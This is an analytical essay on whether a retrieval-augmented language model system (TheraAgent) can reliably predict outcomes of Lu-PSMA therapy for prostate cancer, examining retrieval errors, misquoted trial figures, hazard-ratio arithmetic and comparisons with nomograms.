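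Predictions for the remaining patients would reveal the cue. A man whose cancer has spread only to his liver would get no such reduction, so the model would rank him too favourably compared with men who have bone metastases. Changing the threshold for everyone can't correct that ranking. With one patient in ten affected, the error would hardly change the AUROC for the whole group.

GPT-4o may well give too much weight to alarming details, which would make the errors of MedAgents easier to explain. But GPT-4o's low accuracy on misleading cases is weak evidence for this, because general pessimism would also lower that accuracy. The improvement with RAG is similarly weak evidence that trial results led the model to give those details less weight.

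### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The simplest check would be for Chen and colleagues to publish the number of "yes" answers for each method at each level of difficulty, along with the true outcomes, which they must already have. If GPT-4o's errors on misleading cases were nearly all pessimistic and its "yes" answers were nearly all right, the threshold would be the most likely explanation. Frequent mistakes about patients who look well but do badly would suggest a shortcut, since a pessimistic model should be good at identifying them.

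Scores would be more informative than answers, so researchers could read the probability of the answer word, as Zhan and colleagues did, and then calculate the AUROC among the misleading cases alone. In the table of eight invented patients, these are patients 3, 4 and 5. The pessimistic model ranks patient 5 above the other two, so its AUROC for this group is 1, while the cue-following model ranks him below both and has an AUROC of 0. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend plotting the predicted probabilities separately for patients with and without the outcome, which would show whether the two groups' probabilities overlap or are separate but on the same side of the threshold.

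Researchers could then fit a threshold to measure how much of the problem pessimism explains. With 400 synthetic patients, they could choose GPT-4o's threshold using half of them, across all levels of difficulty, and apply it to the other half. If this raised accuracy on the misleading cases to RAG's level, little of RAG's advantage on those cases could be attributed to the trial passages. The threshold should be the same for every patient, because a separate one for misleading cases would assume that a doctor already knows which cases are misleading.

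TheraAgent's memory needs its own control. Researchers could replace the five similar patients with five random ones who had the same number of good outcomes among them. If the predictions stayed as accurate, their accuracy would depend on the number of good outcomes shown, not on how similar the patients were.

None of these checks would reveal a cue that nearly every patient shares. Researchers would have to edit individual facts in the records to find one.

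## What grounding in trial evidence can do

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model must ground its predictions in trial evidence for them to be reliable. They don't set out the argument step by step, but it seems to need four premises:

1. The search finds the passages that matter for this patient.
2. The passages are correct.
3. The model follows them when they contradict what it would otherwise have predicted.
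4. A result for a group of trial patients applies to this patient.

If all four premises hold, the prediction should reflect the patient's real prospects and not just the most conspicuous details in the record. Each premise needs its own evidence. If each held independently for 90% of patients, all four would hold for only 66%. Some predictions for the other patients would still be right, because a model can reach the right answer with bad evidence or none.

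### Finding the right passages

TheraAgent searches only 23 publications, so it has little irrelevant material to retrieve. The queries are more likely to cause errors. The system builds them from the extracted patient profile, so it can't look up a fact that the extraction agents missed. It may also retrieve facts that make an error worse. For a man with bright bone metastases, a query about bone metastases would return passages linking extensive bone disease with shorter survival. Those passages would be accurate, but they would reinforce the surface cue. A query about PSMA uptake would return encouraging passages instead.

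Two studies tested retrieval in neighbouring areas of cancer medicine. In *Optimizing theranostics chatbots with context-augmented large language models*, Koller, Clement and colleagues (2025) gave five models from 2024 a collection of 197 papers and asked them 35 questions in English and German. Theranostics pairs diagnostic scans with radioactive drugs aimed at the same target. Most of the questions concerned a treatment for neuroendocrine tumours that works on the same principle as Lu-PSMA therapy. Kuangyu Shi is the last author of both this study and TheraAgent.

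The researchers compared a basic search with an improved one, in which a language model first wrote an imaginary document that answered the question and the program looked for real passages resembling it. A model then reordered the results by relevance. For 51 of the 70 questions, Gemini 1.5 with the basic search replied that the passages did not contain the answer. With the improved search, that number fell to about 28. Both searches covered the same papers, so the basic search had probably missed answers that were in them. GPT-4o with the improved search answered all but two questions.

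Some models also cited sources that were not in the collection. GPT-4 did so more than nine times with the basic search and four times with the improved one. A reference in a model's answer therefore does not prove that the search found that paper.

Koller and colleagues did not show that retrieval made the answers more accurate. Their automatic scores measure whether an answer matches the retrieved passages and whether those passages are relevant, but not whether the answer is medically correct. In a comparison by 45 people, only six of them health professionals, answers written without documents did better. The specialists compared only answers written with documents.

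Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy in *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering Strategies in Microsatellite Instability Cancers*. They wrote 250 questions from clinical guidelines and 261 from a database of findings from 492 research papers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 answered them without documents, with guideline passages, with database entries, or with both. Each search supplied three passages.

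Claude Opus 4 did much better on open-ended questions from the research database when it had the right documents. It was correct 89.3% of the time with database entries, compared with 63.6% when it had no documents and simulated a discussion between three experts. However, the questions came from the same database that the program searched, so the answer was always in the collection, which a hospital can't count on.

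GPT-4o did worse when it was given the wrong documents. It answered 95.6% of the multiple-choice guideline questions correctly with guideline passages but only 63.2% with entries from the research database. On questions from papers published after its training data ended, it scored 76% without documents, 55% with guideline passages and 97% with database entries. These three percentages are consistent with a set of only 38 questions. The mismatched passages serve as a rough control for irrelevant evidence. They also lengthened the prompt with real medical text about the same kind of cancer, yet accuracy fell, so the benefit of the matching passages must have come from their content.

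Once the models had documents, failed searches became the largest category of error and often accounted for more than half of all errors. The scoring method favours this result because each wrong answer received only one label, and the assessors checked for a failed search before ignored passages or faulty reasoning. An answer with all three problems would count as a failed search.

Retrieval also made the models decline to answer more often. In one setting, confident wrong answers fell from 97% to 35% of Claude Opus 4's errors, mostly because the model responded that the passages were insufficient. TheraAgent has to answer yes or no, so its predictions don't show when a search has failed.

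### When the cited figure is wrong

Chen and colleagues show a passage about the TheraP trial as an example of retrieval. The passage wrongly presents the PSA response rates for the trial's two drugs (66% for Lu-PSMA therapy and 37% for cabazitaxel) as the rates for high and low PSMA uptake. A sample prediction and the discussion of patient G1_06 also link high uptake to the 66% rate.

This mistake would barely affect an accuracy score. Suppose a forecaster predicts a response whenever the quoted rate is above 50%, and applies this rule to the 99 men assigned to Lu-PSMA therapy in TheraP.

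| Figures used | Prediction for high uptake (35 men, 32 responded) | Prediction for lower uptake (64 men, 33 responded) | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (91% and 52%) | Yes | Yes | 65 of 99 |
| Misquoted (66% and 37%) | Yes | No | 63 of 99 |

The wrong figures reduced the number of correct answers out of 99 by two. None of that loss came from G1_06, because both versions support a "yes" for a man with high uptake.

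The error would matter much more to a doctor choosing a drug for a man with lower uptake. According to the misquoted passage, he has a 37% chance of responding to Lu-PSMA therapy, the same as the overall rate for cabazitaxel, so the two drugs look equally good. In TheraP, 52% of men like him who were assigned Lu-PSMA therapy responded, compared with 32% of those assigned cabazitaxel.

The survival figures have similar problems. For patients without visceral metastases (metastases in internal organs), Chen and colleagues give a hazard ratio of 0.67, which they attribute to VISION, and another of 0.48, for which they name no trial. They can't both be right if they describe the same comparison. The sample prediction also uses the 0.67 to support a PSA response, although a hazard ratio for death or progression has no direct bearing on whether PSA falls.

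The ratio of 2.1 for liver metastases may come from a different kind of comparison. *Quantitative 68Ga-PSMA-11 PET and Clinical Outcomes in Metastatic Castration-resistant Prostate Cancer* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2024) measured the tumours on the scans of 826 VISION participants and found that patients with a larger volume of PSMA-positive tumour died sooner, with hazard ratios from 1.36 to 2.12 depending on the part of the body. If the 2.1 comes from this range, it compares patients by tumour volume, not by whether they had a liver metastasis.

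Without the code, readers can't tell whether these errors are in TheraAgent's knowledge base, in GPT-4o's paraphrases or only in the paper's illustrations. An error in the knowledge base would be the most serious, because the system could retrieve it for every patient with the same feature.

A citation makes such errors possible to find, but someone still has to look up the source. Chen and colleagues could make checking easier by storing each result with its outcome, both groups and the number of patients in each. For example, "37 of 101 men assigned to cabazitaxel" is hard to mistake for a result about low uptake.

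### Whether the model follows the evidence

Retrieving trial evidence is of little use if the model ignores it. A direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, did this with 250 randomised cancer trials from seven major journals. Three models had to decide whether each trial had met its primary endpoint, the main goal its investigators set in advance.

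The altered abstracts reversed whether each trial succeeded or failed and changed as little else as possible. Some prompts also included the original paper's DOI, a code that identifies a publication. A model that had memorized the paper could use the DOI to retrieve the real result. The table shows accuracy, with the altered result counted as correct for altered abstracts.

| Information given | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
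|---|---|---|---|
| Real title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Altered abstract | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Altered abstract with original DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

All three models followed the altered text almost every time. Always answering "positive" would have been right for 58% of the real trials, so the DOI alone carried a little information. Adding the DOI to an altered abstract made almost no difference. Windisch suggests that the DOI occasionally competes with the text, but accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point, or two or three trials, which could easily be chance.

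This is good evidence that current models will accept a clear statement that contradicts the published record. But the task was easier than predicting a patient's outcome, because the abstract usually contained the answer. No passage from VISION states whether a particular man will live for 12 months. A model could accept the passage and still give it too little weight against a long list of bone metastases.

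A model that follows altered abstracts will probably follow misquoted ones too. If the search returns the wrong TheraP figures, a model that follows the abstracts more closely is more likely to use them, so the third premise helps only when the second one holds.

Models may also have memorized the trials before they retrieve anything. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, gave four recent models the designs of 675 Phase 3 cancer trials without the title, registry number or enrolment. The models returned the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials. When they gave a definite answer about whether a trial had finished or stopped early, they were right 72% to 87% of the time. Their recall was biased, however. Of the trials that a model recalled as stopped early, 30% to 53% had finished.

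Memorizing that a trial finished is much easier than memorizing its response rate by PSMA uptake, so Fezzi's results don't prove that models have learned the details a forecaster needs. But they do complicate tests of grounding, because a model that has memorized the VISION results still has that evidence when the passages are removed. A small drop in accuracy may then mean only that the passages repeated what was already in its training data. Researchers could avoid this problem by using trials published after the model's training data ended, or by altering the results as Windisch did.

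Chen and colleagues could test TheraAgent by running the same patients with correct passages, with passages that swap the response rates for high and lower uptake, and with equally long passages about another cancer. If GPT-4o uses the content, the swapped passages should make it less confident that men with high uptake will respond. If the passages about another cancer produced as many extra "yes" answers as the correct passages did, most of the gain would come from a lower threshold for answering "yes".

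### Giving the model a list to choose from

Models can also be grounded in sources other than trial results. In *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?*, Seah, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used a list of side effects written by doctors. They asked seven models which side effects 21 invented breast cancer patients might have after radiotherapy. The models either wrote their answers freely or selected them from the list. Precision is the share of a model's answers that were right, and recall is the share of the true side effects that it found.

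| Model | Precision, free | Precision, with list | Recall, free | Recall, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Supplying a list of side effects improved precision and recall for every model. Asking for 20 to 30 side effects without supplying a list made the answers worse, because the models added wrong ones to reach that number. GPT-5.3's precision fell by 0.21, and its recall didn't improve.

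Part of the gain came from giving models a list that used the same vocabulary as the answer key. A model choosing from the list could no longer predict a bladder problem after breast radiotherapy, as several did when writing freely. A short list also makes high recall easy, so the score of a rule that selected every item would be a useful comparison.

The stronger models' gains in recall are still relevant to surface cues. GPT-5.3 seems to have had information about many side effects that it left out of its answers until it was given the list. A forecaster might similarly have learned that high PSMA uptake is a good sign but not use that fact when a case describes metastases. A checklist of prognostic factors without trial results might correct some of those errors. Chen and colleagues have already extracted 11 such factors for their knowledge base, so they could test the checklist and the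 trial results separately.

### Turning a hazard ratio into a chance

Even a correct passage that the model follows may not answer the question. Suppose the passage states that patients with liver metastases die at 2.1 times the rate of patients without them. To predict whether a patient will live for 12 months, the model also needs to know how many patients in the comparison group do. If 65% of patients without liver metastases live that long, then for patients with them:

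survival = 0.65^2.1 ≈ 0.40, or 40%

The hazard ratio goes in the exponent because deaths reduce the number of people still at risk. If H is the hazard that builds up over the 12 months, the share of patients still alive is e^(−H). Multiplying the hazard by 2.1 at every moment gives e^(−2.1H), which is the original share raised to the power 2.1. A 35% risk of death therefore becomes 60%. Multiplying the risk itself by 2.1 would wrongly give 74%, and would turn a 50% risk into an impossible 105%.

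The hazard ratio alone can't settle a yes/no question about survival, because the answer also depends on baseline survival. A ratio of 2.1 changes the best answer from "yes" to "no" if baseline survival is 65%, but if it is 90%, the ratio lowers survival only to 80% and the answer is still "yes". The liver passage in TheraAgent's example gives the ratio without baseline survival, so GPT-4o would have to find that figure elsewhere or guess.

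The starting figure must also describe the right group. If 65% is the survival of all patients, and 15% of them have liver metastases, that figure already reflects those patients' deaths. Survival is then about 68% for patients without liver metastases and 45% for those with them. Using 40% for the second group would count part of the effect of metastases twice.

The conflicting ratios for visceral metastases make a similar difference. If 40% of patients with such metastases survive for 12 months, a ratio of 0.48 implies that 64% of patients without them do, while a ratio of 0.67 implies 54%.

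VISION's main hazard ratio, 0.62, compares patients who took the drug with patients who did not. Every patient TheraAgent assesses will take the drug, so applying 0.62 to the survival of treated patients would count the drug's benefit twice.

The formula also assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the ratio stays the same throughout the period. Suppose instead that liver metastases multiply the death rate by 3.2 for six months and make no difference after that. If the comparison group's death rate is steady, survival at 12 months is still about 40%, but survival at six months is 50%, compared with 64% under a constant ratio of 2.1. A published hazard ratio averages over the whole trial, so it can give a misleading estimate of survival at any one date.

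### Hazard ratios that share information

Most patients have several relevant factors, and a model given a separate passage for each may multiply the hazard ratios. This is safe only if each ratio already accounts for the other factors, and the example of the 200 invented patients shows the error that can otherwise result. The formula above can also be rearranged to find the hazard ratio between two groups, by dividing the logarithm of one group's survival figure by the logarithm of the other's.

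| Comparison | Survival at 12 months | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Many metastases against few | 39% against 71% | 2.7 |
| Poor blood tests against good | 31% against 79% | 5.0 |
| Both bad signs against neither | 30% against 80% | 5.4 |

Multiplying the first two ratios gives about 13.7. Among patients with neither bad sign, 80% survive 12 months. The combined ratio therefore implies that only 5% of patients with both signs will survive that long, but the true figure is 30%.

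Many metastases and poor blood tests usually occur together, so the ratio of 2.7 for metastases already includes much of the effect of the blood tests, and multiplying by 5.0 counts that effect again. Many metastases multiply the death rate by only about 1.2 among patients with similar blood tests, while poor blood tests multiply it by about 4.4 among patients with a similar number of metastases. The product of these adjusted ratios is about 5.4, which gives the correct 30%.

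Trial reports often present subgroup results one factor at a time, so a system that retrieves them separately will tend to collect unadjusted ratios. For a man with several unfavorable factors, combining these ratios would make the forecast far too pessimistic.

Even adjusted ratios account only for the factors in the same analysis. Kuo and colleagues analysed several scan measurements together. Among patients on the drug, each extra unit of average PSMA uptake was associated with a 12% lower death rate, while a larger tumour load was associated with a higher death rate. A forecaster can combine these two results because they come from the same analysis. But that analysis included no blood tests or other clinical data, so multiplying the combined result by a separate ratio for anaemia could count some of the same information twice.

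### Trial patients and other patients

A trial's results describe only the patients it enrolled. VISION and TheraP both excluded patients whose scans suggested they were less likely to respond. Neither trial has results for those patients, so a search cannot find any.

*Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* (Orcutt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which patients in ordinary care lived a median of six months less than trial participants on the same kinds of treatment. About one in five cancer patients would not qualify for a Phase 3 trial. Strict entry rules probably do not fully explain the survival gap, because in an earlier simulation for advanced lung cancer, changing the rules had little effect on the hazard ratios. Doctors may also tend to enrol the younger and healthier patients among those who qualify.

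Clinical Research News' *AI Platform Aims to Translate Trial Results at the Point of Care* (2025) describes a test in which researchers used health records from a large US database to imitate published trials. A machine-learning model first sorted the patients into low-, medium- and high-risk groups. Low-risk and medium-risk patients had survival times and treatment benefits similar to those in the trials, but the trial results did not apply well to high-risk patients.

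If Lu-PSMA therapy follows the same pattern, trial evidence will be too optimistic for the patients with the worst prospects. Suppose 12-month survival among a hospital's patients without liver metastases is 55% instead of 65%. Even if the ratio of 2.1 is correct there, survival with liver metastases is 28% instead of 40%. Correcting the starting figure isn't enough for a doctor choosing between treatments, because a drug may also benefit high-risk patients less.

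When a patient's appearance is misleading, trial evidence is well suited to correcting an overly pessimistic prediction, as for a man with bright bone metastases who would have qualified for VISION. It is less suited to flagging a serious problem that would have kept a man who looks well out of the trial. TheraAgent's survival errors were mostly optimistic, which would fit this explanation, though 35 patients are too few to confirm it.

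Risk groups are also an imperfect answer, because the forecaster must first assign the patient to one, which is itself a prognosis. A hospital could instead compare predictions with its own patients' outcomes and correct the average error, if it has treated enough of them.

### Retrieval or a nomogram

A nomogram avoids the problem of overlapping ratios because its authors estimate all the weights together. Most nomograms for survival use a Cox model, which adds up the effects of the patient's characteristics:

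log(relative death rate) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Each x is a characteristic, such as haemoglobin, and each b is that characteristic's weight when the model includes the others. *Novel risk scoring system for patients with metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancer* applies the method to Lu-PSMA therapy. It fits separate models for baseline characteristics, body composition and markers of inflammation, then combines the most useful factors in one model. Each factor's points are proportional to its weight in the model.

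For a patient like those in VISION, there is a strong case for using the nomogram. Its weights come from the relevant trial data and account for how the factors overlap. The same inputs always produce the same answer, and the wording of a scan report can't change the weight it gives a metastasis. Because it produces a probability, a hospital can check its calibration and choose a threshold. A language model that reads separate passages has to work out the combined weight of the factors for each patient, with no rule for doing so.

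Nomograms have weaknesses too. *Prediction models for progression to castration-resistant prostate cancer after androgen deprivation therapy*, a narrative review, notes that traditional models of this kind handle interactions and nonlinear relationships poorly and often lack external validation. Gafita and colleagues did test their nomogram at other hospitals. A nomogram also needs specific inputs, so if a hospital didn't measure lactate dehydrogenase, for example, someone has to estimate it or use another tool.

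Retrieval is more useful when the nomogram doesn't cover the patient or the evidence. A search can find a trial published last month, or a report on patients with severe kidney disease, a condition to which the nomogram assigns no points. Retrieval can also help with free text, where the important fact may be one sentence in a letter. In such cases, an imperfect passage may be the only evidence available. A doctor can also check the retrieved passages, while a nomogram's weights reveal little about why a factor matters.

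The two methods can work together. A language model could extract the nomogram's inputs from the record, and an ordinary program could calculate the probability. This would use the language model for extraction, the part of TheraAgent whose removal reduced the number of correct answers the most. The model would then search for evidence about facts that the nomogram leaves out. Any adjustment for these facts should be small unless the evidence accounts for what the nomogram already includes. An extraction error would still make the result wrong, so a doctor should be able to see the inputs.

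Retrieval could also show whether the nomogram applies to a patient. Since July 2026, US doctors have been able to give Lu-PSMA therapy to men whose cancer still responds to hormone therapy. The VISION nomogram is based on data from men with much more advanced disease, but it would return a precise-looking probability for these newly eligible patients without warning. A retrieved passage listing VISION's entry criteria would reveal the mismatch.
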